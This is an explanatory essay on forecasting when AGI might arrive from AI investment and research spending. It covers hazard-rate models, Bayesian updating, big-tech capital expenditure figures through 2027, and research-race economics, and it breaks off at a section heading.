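# Forecasting when AGI will arrive from investment and research spending

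## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. OpenAI names AGI in its mission statement, and the wider industry is spending far more than in any earlier wave of AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and were on track to invest about $755 billion in 2026.

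Knowing all such sums exactly would not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much AGI costs or whether a lack of money is what is holding it back. Getting from a budget to a date takes a model that links the two, and the date tends to depend mostly on how the model links them.

Economists worked on a general version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Since the 1970s, they have modelled research races, in which rival firms pay for research, more research makes an early discovery more likely, and the first firm to make the discovery wins a prize such as a patent. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) was among the founding papers. These economists wanted to know how hard firms would compete, and had little interest in predicting the date of a discovery.

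The dates came from several forecasting reports published from 2020 onward. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors" projected when developers could afford a given amount of computing power, called an anchor, which was typically based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* used a simpler method, treating the decades of AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts to build AGI.

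Economists came back to the subject in 2022, this time treating AGI as the investment. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, asked how long a firm would keep paying for an invention that may never come. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, reframed the question as how likely firms are to invent AGI at all. More recently, Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, started from the puzzle that the United States and China are speeding up, even though standard theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is extreme.

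### What counts as arrival

The working definition of AGI here is close to Davidson's. A collection of narrower programs that together cover the tasks would qualify, so AGI need not be a single system. The definition also includes a price limit, so a system that matched a good lawyer but cost a million dollars an hour would not count as AGI until it became cheaper. Physical work is outside the definition, so software can qualify without being able to do it.

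Other people define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions in use. Some concern performance at work, and others a system's ability to pursue goals or do science unaided. One, "transformative AI", means AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Another scores general intelligence across ten mental abilities, and GPT-5 reached 57 percent on it in 2025. A score is poorly suited to most forecasting models in this field, which require an event that either has or has not happened.

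The choice of definition can easily affect a forecast more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, 69 years later, although the two targets sound similar. Forecasting platforms must write criteria that somebody can check. Checkable targets are usually narrower and easier to meet, so the forecast dates tend to be earlier.

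Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that people often confuse: when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when customers use it widely, and when its effects become visible in productivity, employment or the balance of power. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the gap may be much shorter for AI, but there is no reason to assume there will be none.

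"Arrival" here means the first of these moments. Investors earn money from sales rather than from a system's existence, so their beliefs about AI are mostly about the later moments. A forecaster has to work backwards from those beliefs to estimate a date for AGI.

An arrival probability is the probability that AGI exists by a stated date, given that it does not exist now. The condition matters because the probability changes as years pass without AGI. Suppose a forecaster said in 2016 that there was a 30% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 60% chance by 2036. If there is no AGI in 2026, she should no longer say 60% for 2036. She had put 30 of her 100 percentage points on the years up to 2026, which leaves 70, and 30 of those 70 fall in the next ten years. Her arrival probability for 2036 is now 30/70, or about 43%, even though all she has learned about AI is that it did not arrive by 2026.

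### Hazard rates

Most models that treat invention as a matter of chance use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, applies the term to research, where the event is a discovery.

Suppose the hazard rate for AGI is a constant 5% a year. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is 0.95, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance that AGI arrives within the ten years is therefore about 40%. This is less than the 50% you would get by adding 5% ten times, because each year's 5% applies only if AGI has not already arrived. The table gives this chance for other rates and periods.

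| Hazard rate per year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

Small disagreements about the yearly probability of AGI become large ones over several decades. Two people who put that probability at 1% and 5% roughly agree that AGI is unlikely next year, but the first thinks it probably won't arrive within fifty years, while the second is nearly sure it will.

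The rate need not be constant. If it is 2% this year and 8% next year, the chance of no AGI over the two years is 0.98 × 0.92, and further years multiply in the same way. A constant rate is a rather odd assumption for research because it implies that past work doesn't improve the odds. After ten years without success, the chance for the next ten is still 40%. Doraszelski criticizes the early race models for all having this property, which makes what a firm has learned irrelevant to its chances. In his own model, the hazard depends on both the firm's accumulated knowledge and its current work.

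One can also set the chance of AGI per unit of research spending instead of per year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every $100 billion of research carries a 5% chance of producing AGI. Spending $100 billion a year matches the example above and gives a 40% chance over ten years. Spending $200 billion a year gives 64% over ten years, the same as spending $100 billion a year for twenty. This is the simplest way to link spending to a date, but it makes the strong assumption that the second $100 billion in a year buys as good a chance as the first. That assumption fails if the extra money mostly bids up the salaries of the same few researchers.

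### Priors and evidence

Nobody knows whether 5% is the right rate, because AGI has never arrived and there are no past arrivals to measure it from. The usual approach is to assign probabilities to several possible rates and update them as evidence comes in.

The prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before looking at the evidence, and the posterior is the set held afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

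Suppose someone thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, and ten years then pass without AGI. The probability of this was about 90% if the true rate was 1%, and about 60% if it was 5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 to 60, or 1.5, in favour of the lower rate. Her odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which means 60% on the lower rate and 40% on the higher one. Her estimate of the chance of AGI in the coming year falls from 3% to about 2.6%. This change is smaller than one might expect because ten years without AGI was the more likely outcome under either rate.

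Probabilities of this kind are judgements, unlike an isotope's half-life, which is measured. Davidson explicitly calls his ["reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances"]. Two people can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach very different probabilities because they started from different priors. Abundant evidence would bring their estimates together as the likelihood ratios accumulated, but the prior matters a great deal for an event that has never happened.

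### Two distinctions

Economists distinguish incremental innovation from radical innovation. An incremental innovation is a modest change to an existing product, such as a faster chip of a familiar design. The firm has a fair idea of the cost and the result because it has done similar things before. A radical innovation rests on substantially new technology, and the firm may have to fund it for many years with little to show, hoping that a breakthrough will eventually justify the spending.

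Gries and Naudé classify AGI as a radical innovation, which is hard to dispute under their definition. But people disagree about whether the steps needed to reach it are radical too. Those whom Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists" expect current designs to be enough, given more computing power and steady smaller improvements. If they are right, AGI could be a radical result of mostly incremental steps, and budgets should be fairly informative about when it will arrive. Those who think an important idea is still missing should give budgets less weight, since the cost of finding that idea is much harder to estimate.

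The other distinction is between calculable risk and radical uncertainty. An insurer faces calculable risk because he knows roughly how many houses will burn down, though not which ones, and can set a premium. Under radical uncertainty, the possible outcomes or their frequencies are unknown, so the probabilities cannot be measured, as Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. If AGI's arrival is radically uncertain, the arithmetic of the last few pages is still correct, but it is not clear that anyone can justify the numbers used in it.

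### Money as cause and money as sign

Spending might be evidence about AGI for two quite different reasons, and people often switch between them when arguing about the subject.

Investment can bring AGI closer by paying for researchers, experiments and computing power. Gries and Naudé describe this effect when they write that whether AGI becomes a reality before 2060 "depends on the extent and sustainability of investment" in research. Investors' reasons don't change this effect, because a billion dollars buys the same chips whether their judgment is good or bad.

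Spending can also be evidence of what investors expect. People who stake large sums on AI presumably expect something from it, and one can try to infer those expectations from how much they spend, an approach economists call revealed preference. Wachter and Wachter use capital spending to estimate how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to break even, and get a factor of about 2.7. Their result is a jump in productivity, and AGI as defined here does not appear in the calculation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for similar information in the prices of financial assets. The value of spending as evidence depends on how good the investors' judgement is.

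How much a sign should change a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if AGI is near divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is not. For example, someone might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and then learn of the investment boom. If she thinks such a boom is three times as probable when AGI is near as when it is not, she should raise her estimate to 43%. If she thinks it is only one and a half times as probable, she should raise it to 27%. If firms would have spent the money in either case, she should stay at 20%, however large the total.

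The ratio may be modest. Sarma and colleagues treat the large technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast, which they take seriously because the firms have a lot to lose. But they point out that a firm may spend without believing that AGI is close, because coming second to a rival would be ruinous. Even a small probability of AGI is enough to motivate that kind of spending. The firms with the biggest budgets also often make the boldest public predictions, so their budgets and predictions shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

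One reading can hold when the other does not. If investors are caught up in a mania, their spending is almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive, but it may still hasten AGI because it funds the laboratories. Conversely, a firm could buy many data centres because of a sound, well-informed belief in AI, but use them all to serve customers with existing products and contribute little to research.

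Among the models that follow, those based on research races, counts of past effort and projections of computing power treat money as a cause. The work on how long a firm would keep paying mostly does too. The studies of capital spending and asset prices treat it as a sign. Treating money as a cause requires data on all spending to develop better AI, regardless of who spends it or why. Treating it as a sign requires data on how much investors have chosen to put at risk, and what the money bought matters much less.

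## What AI spending figures measure

The best public figures on AI spending are for capital expenditure (capex), a firm's spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Listed American companies have to report it, and five of them make most of these purchases. The table gives the series that Wachter and Wachter compiled in June 2026, in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from annual reports and earnings disclosures. The 2026 figures come from the firms' forecasts, except Microsoft's, which analysts pieced together from earnings calls because the company files no forecast. No firm had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figures themselves.

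| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

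Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, so the 2026 figure is far above that peak. The percentages are approximate because the firms report worldwide spending, while GDP covers only the United States.

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, at about $150 billion a year. That money paid for ordinary cloud computing, Amazon's warehouses and office buildings as well as for AI, and some of this non-AI spending has presumably continued. An estimate of AI capex alone has to subtract it, but the right amount is a guess. Subtracting $150 billion every year leaves $76 billion in 2024, $231 billion in 2025 and $605 billion in 2026. This lowers the 2026 total by a fifth but makes growth look much faster, since spending multiplies by eight in two years instead of by a little over three.

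Accounting years also distort the growth rate. The 2025 row uses fiscal years, which end in June for Microsoft and May for Oracle, while the 2026 row covers roughly the calendar year, so the rows are about eighteen months apart for these two firms. According to the quarterly results that Wachter and Wachter quote, Microsoft spent about $83 billion and Oracle about $34 billion in calendar 2025, which raises the five-firm total to roughly $413 billion. This correction lowers 2026 growth from the 98% that the table implies to 83%.

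### Third-quarter results and forecasts to 2028

Spending has since exceeded the June figures. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted just over $210 billion in spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the same firms and quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Nearly all of the difference is in Amazon's spending, which Fitzgerald puts at $78.7 billion and the newspaper at $75.8 billion. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which amount to buying an asset in instalments.

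The four firms now expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January. Wachter and Wachter used a figure of $690 billion for these four, so their total is already about $40 billion too low.

Four forecasts for 2027 include the figure $1.4 trillion, but they are hard to compare. JPMorgan expects AI-related capex almost to double to that level in 2027, according to Para's *Yapay zeka yatırımlarında rekor beklenti* (2026). UBS also forecasts $1.4 trillion, as Asianet Newsable reported in November, but starts from $1 trillion in 2026, so its growth rate is only 40%. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, so the total for the year would be lower. In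 June, Goldman's main forecast for the largest cloud firms alone was $1.1 trillion, and $1.4 trillion was its most optimistic case, according to 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*.

The next table compares these with other forecasts from 2026, in billions of dollars. Bank of America's forecast comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and Goldman's November forecast for cloud firms comes from *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026). In the two Goldman and JPMorgan rows, the 2026 entries that begin with "about" were calculated from the growth rates the banks gave.

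| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, October | AI capex of major technology firms | over 600 | over 1,000 | – |
| UBS, November | AI capex in aggregate | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| JPMorgan, November | AI-related capex | about 700 | 1,400 | little growth |
| Goldman Sachs, November | Capex of the largest cloud firms | about 800 | 1,200 | – |
| Goldman Sachs, November | AI hardware and intellectual property, annual rate at year-end | over 900 | 1,400 | – |
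| Bank of America | Capex of the largest cloud firms | – | 1,163 | – |

UBS's two forecasts for 2026 are $400 billion apart, although The Tribune reported the lower one just a month before the higher. Most of the gap must come from how each forecast defines AI spending, because UBS's upward revision of its aggregate forecast in November can hardly explain such a large difference so late in the year. UBS attributes 80% of its aggregate to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. If that share holds for 2026, the five companies will spend $800 billion. SpaceX plans to invest about $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua, which leaves around $710 billion for the other four, or nearly everything they expect to spend on any purpose. The lower forecast, from October, looks more like AI spending alone, since it is close to the $605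 billion obtained above by subtracting the pre-boom level.

The forecasters agree more about 2028, when most expect spending to slow sharply. UBS's figures imply growth of 7%, Morgan Stanley expects 12% for cloud firms, and Capital Economics projects a fall of about 10% in AI investment. One reason is that the four largest spenders have less cash left over. By Fitzgerald's count, their free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital spending) was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

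These predictions deserve some caution, because analysts also expected a slowdown in 2027. In June, their consensus was that spending by the largest cloud firms would grow 22% in 2027, to $920 billion. Goldman now forecasts 50% growth, though Entext, a London research firm, still expects about 25%.

The stock of equipment would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly, because chips bought in 2026 will still work in 2028. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and they put the five firms' stock at $620 billion in 2022. Their capex figures then imply a stock of about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026 and $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027. If capex stayed at $1,090 billion in 2028, the stock would still grow by about 25% that year. In their own accounts, the firms mostly assume that servers last five or six years, which would make the stock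 larger.

Spending could fall while progress speeds up. UBS would reconsider its forecast if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing that AI needs, or if bigger investments stopped producing much better AI. Either event could reduce capital spending, but the first would suggest that AGI will arrive sooner and the second that it will arrive later.

### What capex leaves out and what can be counted twice

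American accounting rules require firms to report purchases of property and equipment as a line item, but firms decide for themselves what to call capital expenditure (capex). Meta includes repayments on finance leases, which raised its 2025 figure from $69.7 billion to $72.2 billion. Amazon's $132 billion for that year would be $128 billion after deducting equipment sales and incentives. These differences are small compared with the growth in capex over time.

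Capex totals include non-AI assets. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, or about 65%. Amazon also invests in robots and satellites, and its cloud division hosts many ordinary websites and databases. AI spending also buys things other than chips. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment that quarter into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. Higher prices can also raise the total without adding computing power. When Meta raised its 2026 forecast by $10 billion in April, it gave more expensive components as the main reason.

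Some equipment never appears in the capex of the firm that operates it. Oracle's customers often pay for chips in advance, or buy the chips themselves and deliver them to Oracle's data centres. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the peak of the build-out, the equipment in those centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle's capex suggests. Meta owns a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. It is contributing about $8 billion, so its partners bear most of the cost.

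The five-firm series also omits the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that own data centres and sell computing to others. Four neoclouds and xAI together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend roughly $95 billion in 2026. CoreWeave's share includes chips it bought on credit, mainly from Nvidia. These would not appear in a count of cash payments until CoreWeave paid for them.

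The neoclouds' capex can be added to that of the other five because when Microsoft buys computing from CoreWeave, it records a running cost, and the machines appear only in CoreWeave's capex. But if a cloud firm takes a whole data centre on a finance lease, it may record the building as its own asset, although the landlord has already reported the construction cost. Adding the two companies' capex then counts the building twice.

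Supplier financing can also cause double counting. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of the chip maker's products. The AI company has bought only $10 billion of chips, but adding the investment to the purchase gives $20 billion of "AI spending". Adding an AI company's computing bill to its cloud provider's capex also double counts, because the provider pays for its machines largely with that money. The sums involved are growing. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

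National statistics avoid some of these problems but have their own. According to Goldman Sachs, American investment statistics undercount semiconductors, and imported equipment does not add to GDP because statisticians subtract imports. The bank expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027, but only 0.2 points without semiconductors. A large increase in global capital spending can therefore have a modest effect on measured American output.

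### How much of it goes on research

Capex is a poor guide to research spending, which is what firms spend on developing better AI rather than serving customers with existing AI. A company can switch the same chips between the two. Capex also leaves out researchers' salaries. Companies that rent their computing, as OpenAI did for nearly all of its work in 2024, may have large research budgets and little capex.

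The most detailed public estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, relied on press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on computing to train models and $1.8 billion on computing to serve customers. The reports also included a $1 billion charge for research computing, whose cost was spread over several years. Aigazine summarized Epoch's final estimate as about $7 billion, with $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for serving customers. This implies that Epoch valued the research computing bought in 2024 at about $2 billion, twice the reported charge.

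Less than 10% of the $5 billion spent on research computing, and about 7% of the whole bill, went into final training runs, which produce the released versions of models. These runs cost about $400 million for GPT-4.5 and $80 million for OpenAI's other models combined. The remaining $4.5 billion or so paid for basic research, experiments and unreleased models.

Epoch AI itself describes estimates based on these press reports as quite uncertain, and says it is not entirely clear what the $1 billion refers to. The $2 billion for serving customers also excludes machines that Microsoft ran separately. But the finding that final runs account for a small share of spending has some independent support. Denain and Wu (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using evidence that became available when two Chinese developers, MiniMax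 and Z.ai, went public.

The cost of the largest training run can also fall while the research budget rises. GPT-5 used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations had each used about 100 times more than the last. Yet OpenAI's computing budget rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to perhaps $17 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. That is a sevenfold increase in two years, while the five large firms' capex little more than tripled. A forecaster who measured effort by the cost of each new flagship model would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

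Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. If all five devoted the same share of their computing to research as OpenAI did in 2024, their research would use at most about 36% of the world total. This is a rough upper limit, and the true share may have fallen as more people use AI products.

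Figures for research staff are scarcer, and Alphabet comes closest to publishing one. It reported an operating loss of $7.66 billion on group-level activities in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The loss equals about 15% of the company's capex for the quarter, but it combines pay with other research costs and some unrelated items. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how many researchers they employ, how they allocate computing, and what fraction of research spending goes on capital instead of labour. It suggests that companies report the last two to governments confidentially, because the information is commercially sensitive.

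That fraction would also be useful if AI systems take over research tasks. A company might then spend less on salaries and more on computing while getting more research done, and a forecaster who measured research effort by payroll would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

### Commitments

A commitment is a contract or announced plan to spend later, and commitments have been growing faster than capex. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion at the end of March 2026 to $924 billion at the end of September, according to the company's quarterly filing. The contracts extend past 2031 and cover video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, so not all of the total is for AI. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet begun. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun,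 mostly for data centres, rose from $93 billion to $197 billion in the nine months to March 2026.

Many of these sums will turn into capex when the equipment arrives or the lease starts, so adding them to a capex forecast would count the same money twice. Alphabet has given guarantees of up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment, but it will pay only if those companies or their tenants cannot.

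One company's spending commitment is often another's expected revenue. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's own chips from 2027, and Anthropic has secured up to five gigawatts. Wachter and Wachter cite both agreements in support of their $285 billion estimate for Amazon in 2027, so the estimate depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic being able to pay. Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, accounts for $16.8 billion of the $568 billion of revenue Alphabet has under contract.

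Commitments are less reliable the further ahead they reach. The firms' plans for the current year have been fairly accurate and, if anything, too low. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX intends to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027. Its AI business spent $12.7 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expected about $60 billion for 2027. The SpaceX plan is more than four times that forecast, so it is better treated as an ambition until the company has raised the money.

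When a firm misses its spending target, the reason matters. Microsoft recently cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. This postpones some computing power but doesn't suggest that Microsoft has lost confidence in AI. Alibaba's position is less clear. It may reportedly lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide. Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028. JPMorgan's strategists think such caution may be an early sign of the slowdown they expect.

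Cancellations by smaller firms would have a limited effect on total AI spending. UBS considers delays, repricing and mergers more likely than a general collapse, partly because the indebted neoclouds account for only about 8% of AI capex. But delays can take a while to show in the figures. JPMorgan expects much of the money raised in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028, so spending could keep rising after investors become reluctant to fund new sites.

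### Which figures a forecast needs, and which are missing

A forecaster who treats money as a cause of AGI needs figures for annual research spending, including salaries, and capex is a bad substitute for them. To treat past effort as a series of failed attempts, she needs those figures going back decades, but the five-firm capex series begins in 2022.

To project computing power, a forecaster needs to know how much one developer can spend on training a single system. Worldwide capital expenditure sets an upper limit on this amount, but the limit is far too high if many companies share the machines. The forecaster also needs the price of computing to convert dollars into operations.

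A model of how long a firm will keep paying should use the firm's research budget, its cash flow and the part of its commitments it cannot cancel. Capex and commitments are most useful for inferring what investors believe. Even then, a forecaster should separate spending the firm funds itself from spending its suppliers or customers have financed.

Private companies are the largest gap in the American data. OpenAI's figures come mostly from press reports, and those for the neoclouds Crusoe and Lambda are estimates from similar sources. Such a gap can close quickly when a company files to go public. Outsiders had no audited figures for xAI's capex until SpaceX did so in May 2026 and disclosed them back to 2023.

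The five-firm series excludes Chinese spending. *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that forecasters expect American AI spending to far exceed China's, but China's is not negligible. Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target, if the company keeps it, would equal about 13% of the capacity that JPMorgan expects the whole industry to add between 2027 and 2031. Dollar totals may also understate what Chinese firms can do if they pay less for construction, power or researchers.

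## Invention as a chance event that spending makes more likely

A complete record of research spending would still leave a forecaster needing a rule that turns dollars into a chance of success. Economists who study research races use a simple one. In its most convenient form, a firm that spends x a year has a hazard rate of

h = λx^γ

where λ (lambda) is the hazard that one unit of spending buys and γ (gamma) controls how much the hazard rises with further spending. The probability that the discovery arrives by a given date is

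1 − exp(−∫h dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard from now until that date. Call this sum the accumulated hazard. A hazard of 5% a year for twenty years accumulates to 1, which gives a probability of 63%. (The earlier table of hazard rates has 64% because it compounds once a year instead of continuously.)

In Loury's original model, several identical firms each pay a lump sum at the start for a random discovery date, and the firm with the earliest date wins the prize. The firms' hazards add up, so three firms with a hazard of 2% a year each give the industry a hazard of 6%. Loury doesn't specify a formula for h. Doubling a small laboratory's budget can more than double its hazard, as long as returns eventually diminish.

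### How much more chance does more money buy?

Ten times the spending multiplies the hazard by 10 if γ is 1, but only by about 3.2, the square root of 10, if γ is 0.5. Suppose AGI has a hazard of 2% a year at today's spending, which means an 18% chance of arriving within ten years. A permanent tenfold increase in spending would raise that chance to 86% if γ is 1, but only to 47% if γ is 0.5.

Nobody can measure γ for AGI directly, since that would require watching AGI arrive at different levels of spending. *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* (Hussain) makes the hazard proportional to the square root of spending, so γ is 0.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same exponent for the effect of computing power on AI progress. Both papers assume this value, so their agreement is only weak evidence for it.

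The forecast also depends on whether returns diminish within each firm or across the industry. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the industry spends $100 billion. If five firms spend $20 billion each and returns diminish separately within each firm, their combined hazard is 2.2 times that of a single firm with the whole budget. This is plausible if the firms are trying different ideas. If they are building much the same system and hiring from the same pool of researchers, they are closer to one big laboratory. A forecaster who puts the industry's total spending into the formula is assuming the second case, perhaps without realizing it.

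### Why races attract too much money

Loury found that competing firms spend more than would be best for them as a group. When a firm raises its budget, part of its added chance of winning comes from its rivals' chances. The firm counts this part as a benefit, but the group gains nothing from it.

Suppose five firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no firm cares when the prize is won. Each firm does best by spending $16 billion if the others do the same, so together they spend $80 billion to win $100 billion. If they all halved their budgets, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and would save $8 billion. But a firm that expected the other four to spend only $8 billion each would want to spend about $25 billion itself, so a pact to cut budgets would fail unless someone enforced it. In Loury's model,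 new firms also keep joining until expected profit falls to zero.

Total spending can exceed the prize if the losers end up worse off than before the race. Suppose each loser in the example also forfeits $50 billion of existing business. The gap between winning and losing is now $150 billion, so each firm spends $24 billion and the total is $120 billion. Each firm loses $44 billion on average, but it would lose $50 billion by staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar race for AGI, with a "suicide region" where firms invest as fast as possible despite negative expected returns. Sharing the prize would eliminate this region by making losing less costly.

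Gan estimates how much such a contest might speed up AI development. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule set their research effort for their joint benefit. Gan took the 18 months as an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario also assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, so the estimated gap is only as reliable as these two guesses.

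Economists disagree about whether races lead to more research than is best for society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) finds that competition can push research beyond the social optimum, and that firms may work too fast while taking too few risks. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* presents a model in which the market does too little research. Loury's result on overspending does not account for the possibility that an invention is worth far more to the public than to its inventor.

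A forecaster of dates doesn't need to settle that dispute, because wasteful research spending still raises the hazard. The waste matters more to someone inferring investors' beliefs from their spending. In the example above, $120 billion of spending doesn't imply that the prize is worth at least $120 billion.

How firms react to new rivals also depends on the model's assumptions. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when more rivals enter, although the first discovery still comes sooner on average. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, having firms pay as they go until one succeeds instead of paying up front, and found that each firm spends more. A rival's success then ends a firm's spending as well as its chance of winning, so competition reduces the expected cost of research along with the expected reward. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they buy data centres up front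 and pay researchers month by month.

### Why nobody can estimate λ

The formula is of little use without a value for λ, and AGI has no past successes from which to calculate one.

Let E be all past effort, meaning x^γ added up over the years, so that the accumulated hazard to date is λE. The probability of getting this far without AGI is exp(−λE), which is highest when λ is zero. The record therefore fits best with AGI being impossible, but it can still rule out a large λ. If λ were above 3/E, the chance of no success so far would be less than 5%, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. This makes 3/E an upper bound on λ at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug has harmed nobody in a trial. If 3,000 patients took it safely, the true rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000.

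The drug researchers have an easier task, though, because they can compare the next thousand patients with the last three thousand, whereas an AI forecaster has to work out how future effort compares with all past effort. If future effort is F, the highest arrival probability consistent with the bound is 1 − exp(−3F/E), and the lowest is zero. The table shows this range for several values of F/E, and how long it takes to put in that much effort. The constant-effort column assumes fifty years of past research, and the growth columns assume that effort has always grown at the rate shown.

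| Future effort as a multiple of past effort | Range of arrival probability | Time needed at constant effort | Time needed if effort grows 10% a year | Time needed if effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 26% | 5 years | 1 year | under 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0 to 78% | 25 years | 4 years | 7 months |
| 1 | 0 to 95% | 50 years | 7 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 0 to over 99% | 200 years | 17 years | 2.3 years |

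When effort is steady, past failure limits how likely success is in the near future. Fifty years without success would put the chance of success in the next five at 26% or less. If effort doubles every year, the same record is compatible with almost any probability of success within two or three years, because most of the effort ever made will come after the forecast. AI is closer to the case of doubling effort. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 are about twice what it spent on computing in 2024 and 2025 together.

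Diminishing returns soften this somewhat. If spending doubles every year but γ is 0.5, effort grows by only 41% a year, and the upper limit for the coming year is 71% instead of 95%. But calculating this limit requires knowing γ, and the absence of AGI is no more informative about γ.

The upper bound excludes only the values of λ that would make the record surprising, and it does not assign probabilities to the rest. A forecaster still needs a prior for λ to turn the bound into a single probability.

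### Doubt about whether success is possible

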